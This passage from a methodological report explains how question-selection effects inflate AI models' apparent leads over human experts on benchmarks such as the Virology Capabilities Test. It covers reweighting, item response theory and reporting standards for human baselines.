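SecureBio gives only a combined total for the VCT, but even that limits how much of the lead selection from the pool can explain. If the pool had exactly 500 questions, the test kept 64.4% of them. If the virologists also matched o3 on the rejected questions, o3's headline lead of 21.7 points would fall to about 14 over the whole pool (0.644 × 21.7). To cancel the lead, the virologists would have to be about 39 points ahead on the rejected questions. That seems unlikely, because models usually do well on problems that are easy to look up. But the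 calculation leaves out faults that nobody submitted.

The stored sample of rejected items has to be random, because keeping only the interesting ones would introduce another selection effect. If test makers release item-level data, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* urges, they should also include the scores on rejected items and the stage at which each was rejected.

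### Reweighting the kept questions

*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for selection by counting each item in proportion to how many similar items it stands for. If an item had a one-in-ten chance of entering the test, it counts ten times:

pool lead = Σ (Dᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ (1 / πᵢ), summed over the tested items

Here Dᵢ is the model lead on item i, and πᵢ is the chance that the item entered the tested set.

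In the example below, a test maker has 300 searchable items and keeps 10% of them, along with all 200 unsearchable ones.

| | Searchable items | Unsearchable items | Kept set | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 300 | 200 | 230 | 500 |
| Experts | 80% | 25% | 32% | 58% |
| Model | 85% | 45% | 50% | 69% |
| Model lead | 5 points | 20 points | 18 points | 11 points |

The kept set contains 30 searchable items and 200 unsearchable ones, so its 18-point lead mostly reflects the model's 20-point lead on unsearchable items. Counting each searchable item ten times restores the original mix and reduces the lead to 11 points, so selection accounts for 7 of the 18 points.

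Reweighting works only if the 30 searchable items are typical of the 300, and items that pass a real filter may not be. They may be the ones that baffled the searcher, and experts might find them harder too. If the experts scored 60% on those 30 items and the model 80%, reweighting would give a lead of 20 points, nearly twice the true figure.

Testing a random sample of the rejects solves this problem, because the test maker then knows each item's chance of being tested. In the example, the test maker could draw 27 of the 270 rejected items at random and count each one ten times. The 30 searchable items that survived the filter would count once each, since the test maker tests all of them.

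As with practice-weighted scores, reweighting makes the result less precise. The 30 searchable items carry 60% of the weight, and they alone make the model's reweighted score uncertain by about 4 points. Testing 100 randomly chosen searchable items would reduce that uncertainty to about 2 points.

Most of the cost is the experts' time. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, paying three experts to spend half an hour on each of 100 rejected questions would cost about $15,000. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

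Each expert needs to answer only some of the questions. *RAIL* (2026), a test of models that process sound, drew 20 items at random for each of 32 abilities from a benchmark of about 6,000 items. Each of the 24 participants answered 100 of the 640 items drawn, and every item received between two and five human answers. The researchers scored the models on the same 640. Researchers could use this design with experts in a troubleshooting test, provided they drew items from the whole pool and not only from the finished test.

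### Kinds of question with no survivors

If the test maker kept no searchable items and stored none of the rejects, weighting can't be used to estimate the pool lead. The searchable items had zero chance of inclusion, so their weight (1/0) is undefined, and there are no scores to apply it to. The 20-point lead on the unsearchable items contributes 8 points to the pool lead (0.4 × 20). The searchable items, the other 60% of the pool, could add anything from −60 to +60 points, so the pool lead could be anywhere from −52 to 68 points.

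An evaluator could narrow that range by assuming that the model's lead on searchable items is, say, between −10 and 10 points. The pool lead would then be between 2 and 14 points, but this narrower range would depend on the assumption, not on any test of those items.

The VCT has this problem with any fault that its topic rules excluded or that contributors thought too trivial to submit. Nobody wrote questions about those faults, so even the rejected questions wouldn't help.

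### Plotting the lead against difficulty

An evaluator can sort the questions by difficulty and check whether the model's lead grows as the questions get harder. As in the studies of overconfidence, the evaluator should use one group of people to measure difficulty and another to supply the baseline, because luck in people's answers will create a trend if the same group is used for both.

The 200-item pool from the section on expert mistakes shows why. Experts solve 80% of its easier half and 40% of its harder half, and this time the model is exactly as good as they are on every item. One expert answers all 200 items and misses 80, and the evaluator sorts the pool by those answers.

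| | First expert | Second expert | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 items the first expert missed | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 120 items the first expert solved | 100% | 67% | 67% |

The model seems to lead the first expert by 50 points on hard items and trail by 33 on easy ones. It is level with the second expert on both.

The same numbers give β, the change in the model's accuracy for each point of change in the experts'. Between the two rows, the model and the second expert both gain 17 points, so β is 1. A model that solved 60% of every kind of item (β = 0) would lead the second expert by 10 points on the hard items and trail by 7 on the easy ones. That change in its lead would be real.

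SecureBio could make this plot from the answers it already has if at least two virologists answered most questions. Swapping the two groups and averaging the results would make better use of a small number of experts.

A flat line would suggest that choosing hard questions had not changed the lead much. If the lead grows with difficulty, the evaluator can use β to estimate the lead on easier faults, but the estimate becomes less reliable the further those faults are from any in the test. The plot also doesn't show the effect of selecting questions for reasons other than difficulty, such as whether an answer is online.

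### A common scale for people and models

Percentages make leads awkward to compare because they squeeze together near 0% and 100%. An expert who solves 95% of the faults leaves a model room for a lead of only 5 points. *Item response theory*, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers, avoids this by estimating ability and difficulty separately. In its simplest form, known as the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is:

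P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The unit is a *logit*. An advantage of one logit produces a lead of 23 points on items that experts solve half the time, but only 3 points on items they solve 95% of the time.

An item shows *differential item functioning* if, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines it, test-takers of equal ability from different groups have systematically different chances of answering it correctly. Adding a term to the formula allows for this:

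P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b − dG))

G is 1 for models and 0 for experts, and d is the item's extra difficulty for models. If d is negative, the item favours models.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* looked for such items by using logistic regression to predict whether a student answered each item correctly, based on the student's ability and group. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) estimated each item's difficulty separately for two groups of students, put the estimates on a common scale and tested whether they differed.

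Researchers have started to use these methods to compare people with AI models. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applied them to a school chemistry test and a university entrance exam, using answers from human learners and six chatbots. Subject experts then studied the flagged items.

That last step is necessary because the statistics don't show why an item favours one side. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of its attempts at a physics question that 87% of students answered correctly. The researchers traced the failure to the question's translation, so the result revealed little about the model's grasp of physics.

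These methods need many answers. If ten experts each have a 25% chance of solving an item, the estimate of its difficulty has a standard error of about 0.7 logits. Few individual items would show a clear difference, so an evaluator with ten experts should compare whole classes of items, such as searchable and unsearchable ones.

Using simulated experts to save money is risky. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to have models answer as human candidates would, and finds that the models can often rank items by difficulty but get the absolute level of difficulty wrong. In one case, the typical error was 1.90 on a scale where the items ranged only from −2 to 2.

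### Why the choice of reference items matters

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If every item in a test favoured models by one logit, the results would look the same as those of a fair test taken by models one logit more able. An analysis of the test alone can therefore show that some items favour models more than others do, but not that the test as a whole favours them.

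To go further, an evaluator has to choose *anchor items*, which the analysis treats as equally fair to both groups. If we treat the experts as one test-taker and the model as another, the reweighting example shows how much the estimate depends on this choice.

| Anchor items | Model's advantage on the anchors | Predicted model score on the other items | Actual score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
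| Searchable | 0.35 logits | 32% | 45% | Unsearchable items favour the model |
| Unsearchable | 0.90 logits | 91% | 85% | Searchable items favour the experts |

Both rows use the same four scores. If the finished test contained only unsearchable items, the model would seem to lead by 0.90 logits, and nothing would look unusual.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared versions of a test in several languages, using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. This method doesn't assume that the groups are equally able, but it wouldn't help with a test whose items all favour models, because the ranking stays the same when every item shifts by the same amount. A random sample of everyday faults would provide better anchors for a troubleshooting test. The model's lead on those faults would reflect its lead in ordinary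 work, and any further lead on the test's own questions would be due to how the test maker chose them.

It is also disputed whether people and models belong on one scale at all. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that comparing their scores as measures of the same trait requires *measurement invariance*:

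F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

For scores to be comparable across groups, test-takers with the same level of the underlying trait must have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. On this view, a virologist and a model with the same VCT score don't necessarily have the same skill.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that people's and models' errors correlate well enough to put both on a common scale, given a good proxy for difficulty. Results from school tests are mixed. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), models' answers matched human difficulty best on a set of reading questions, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.56. On some history questions for younger pupils, models were more confident of the right answer on those the pupils found harder.

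The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* places groups of people on the same scale as AI models. Across all 38 benchmarks, average people seemed more capable than experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which were hard for models, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. The expected order appeared only after the researchers removed eight benchmarks on which the difficulty for humans didn't match the difficulty for AI models. Removing them made the scale easier to interpret, but it also selected for tests that fit the scale.

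Evaluators can still count solved faults fairly. If a model fixes 60 of 100 randomly chosen pump faults and an engineer fixes 50, the model leads by 10 points whether or not they have the same kind of skill. The common scale matters when an evaluator uses results on one kind of fault to predict the lead on another. Until someone has tested that scale for troubleshooting, the reweighted lead is safer evidence because it relies on scores for the questions themselves.

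### Sampling from fault logs

If a laboratory or company keeps a fault log, an evaluator can draw a random sample from it, give the original descriptions to a model and to experts, and calculate a practice-weighted score.

The sample doesn't have to match the log's mix as long as the evaluator records each fault's chance of selection. In a log of 900 routine faults and 100 rare ones, a plain random sample of 100 would contain only about 10 rare faults. The evaluator could instead test 50 of each kind, then count each routine fault 18 times and each rare one twice in the overall score. This gives a useful estimate for rare faults without giving them too much weight.

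Logs are incomplete because people seldom record problems they fix in a minute. One laboratory's faults also may not resemble another's. Sampling from several laboratories would help but would cost more.

SecureBio also suggests comparing novices' failures in laboratory trials with benchmark results, to see whether a model that led participants into a common mistake with a method also fails questions about that method. A large trial costs millions of dollars, and developers may replace the tested models within months. If benchmark scores predicted trial results, evaluators could test new models far more cheaply.

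### What a human baseline should report

All of these steps depend on a sound expert baseline. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing human baselines and, according to a summary by General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, found them neither rigorous enough nor well documented enough for reliable comparisons with AI.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew on that work to write a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Under the standard, developers should report the number of experts, their qualifications and how the test maker recruited them. They should also report the experts' scores with margins of error, the time and tools the experts had, what motivated them, and any differences between their test and the model's. Experts with too little time or motivation can make the baseline artificially low, so the model looks more dangerous than it is.

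McCaslin and colleagues also recommend basing the number of experts on how precise the result needs to be. If individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of 12 experts has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. With 50 experts, the margin falls to just over 3 points.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly recommends giving people and models the same instructions, answer format and tools. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, shows how much effort a strong baseline can take. In that test, 24 paid experts studied the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and at least two attempted each task. The best attempt became the baseline, which favours the experts if the model has only one try. For example, if two engineers each have an independent 40% chance of fixing a pump, at least one succeeds 64%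 of the time.

Developers have followed such advice only partly. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports published before the STREAM standard. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline for the VCT. Google DeepMind did not, but it was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals for its VCT score.

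When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, they had to compare an expert baseline from the harder multiple-response version of the VCT with the model's score on the single-answer version. They say so in a caption, but a reader who missed it would overestimate the lead.

Reporting is still uneven in 2026, as xAI's VCT score without an expert baseline shows.

Even full compliance with STREAM would leave much of the selection effect hidden. STREAM asks developers who use only part of a test to explain how they chose the questions, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that picking unusually difficult ones can set too high a standard. But STREAM's criteria on test construction don't cover how many candidate questions the original test maker discarded for being easy or searchable. Adding that count and the scores on a sample of the discarded questions would make STREAM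 much more useful for interpreting a lead.

### When it makes sense to favour hard questions

Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities have good reason to include a larger share of hard questions than real work contains. A project often fails at its hardest step, and a test of mostly routine problems would hardly measure whether a model can help with it.

Suppose restoring an old pump takes five repairs. A beginner has a 95% chance of completing each of the first four and a 20% chance of completing the fifth, so the whole job succeeds about 16% of the time. Advice that made the first four repairs certain would raise the job's success rate to only 20%, while advice that raised the chance of completing the fifth to 60% would raise the job's success rate to about 49%. An evaluator who wants to know how much a model helps should therefore concentrate on the fifth repair, even if it rarely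 comes up.

SecureBio adds that wrongly declaring a model safe does far more harm than wrongly declaring it dangerous. If the first mistake does 20 times as much harm, precautions are worth taking whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 5% (1/21). An ambiguous test result can justify them.

These arguments hold only if the questions are hard for the people who might misuse the advice and cover steps those people can't avoid. A search filter helps because it removes problems that a non-expert could solve without a model. It can therefore make the model's score more informative about danger, but also make the model's lead over experts less representative of ordinary work. Choosing questions because experts missed them is harder to justify, as the example of the stuck technician showed.

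Questions that current models fail are a poor choice for a safety evaluation because they could make a dangerous model look harmless. Failing a hard test is also weak evidence of safety if the test leaves out easier questions that would still stop a beginner. McCaslin and colleagues note that doing badly on a very easy test is much clearer evidence that a model lacks an ability. A safety evaluation therefore needs some easier questions too.

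Evaluators should also decide before testing which scores would change their conclusion. Reed and colleagues found no report that stated concretely what results would have proved its conclusions wrong. If the threshold is the experts' score on deliberately hard questions, a model may cross it while still being worse than experts at ordinary troubleshooting. That false alarm may be acceptable, but evaluators should present the result as a reason for caution, not as proof that the model is the better troubleshooter.

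Missing a danger can do serious harm, which justifies acting on weaker evidence but not reporting a larger lead than the evidence supports. An evaluator who deliberately includes extra hard questions can record each question's chance of selection and publish both the model's score on the hard questions, for judging danger, and the lead reweighted using those chances, for comparing the model with experts.
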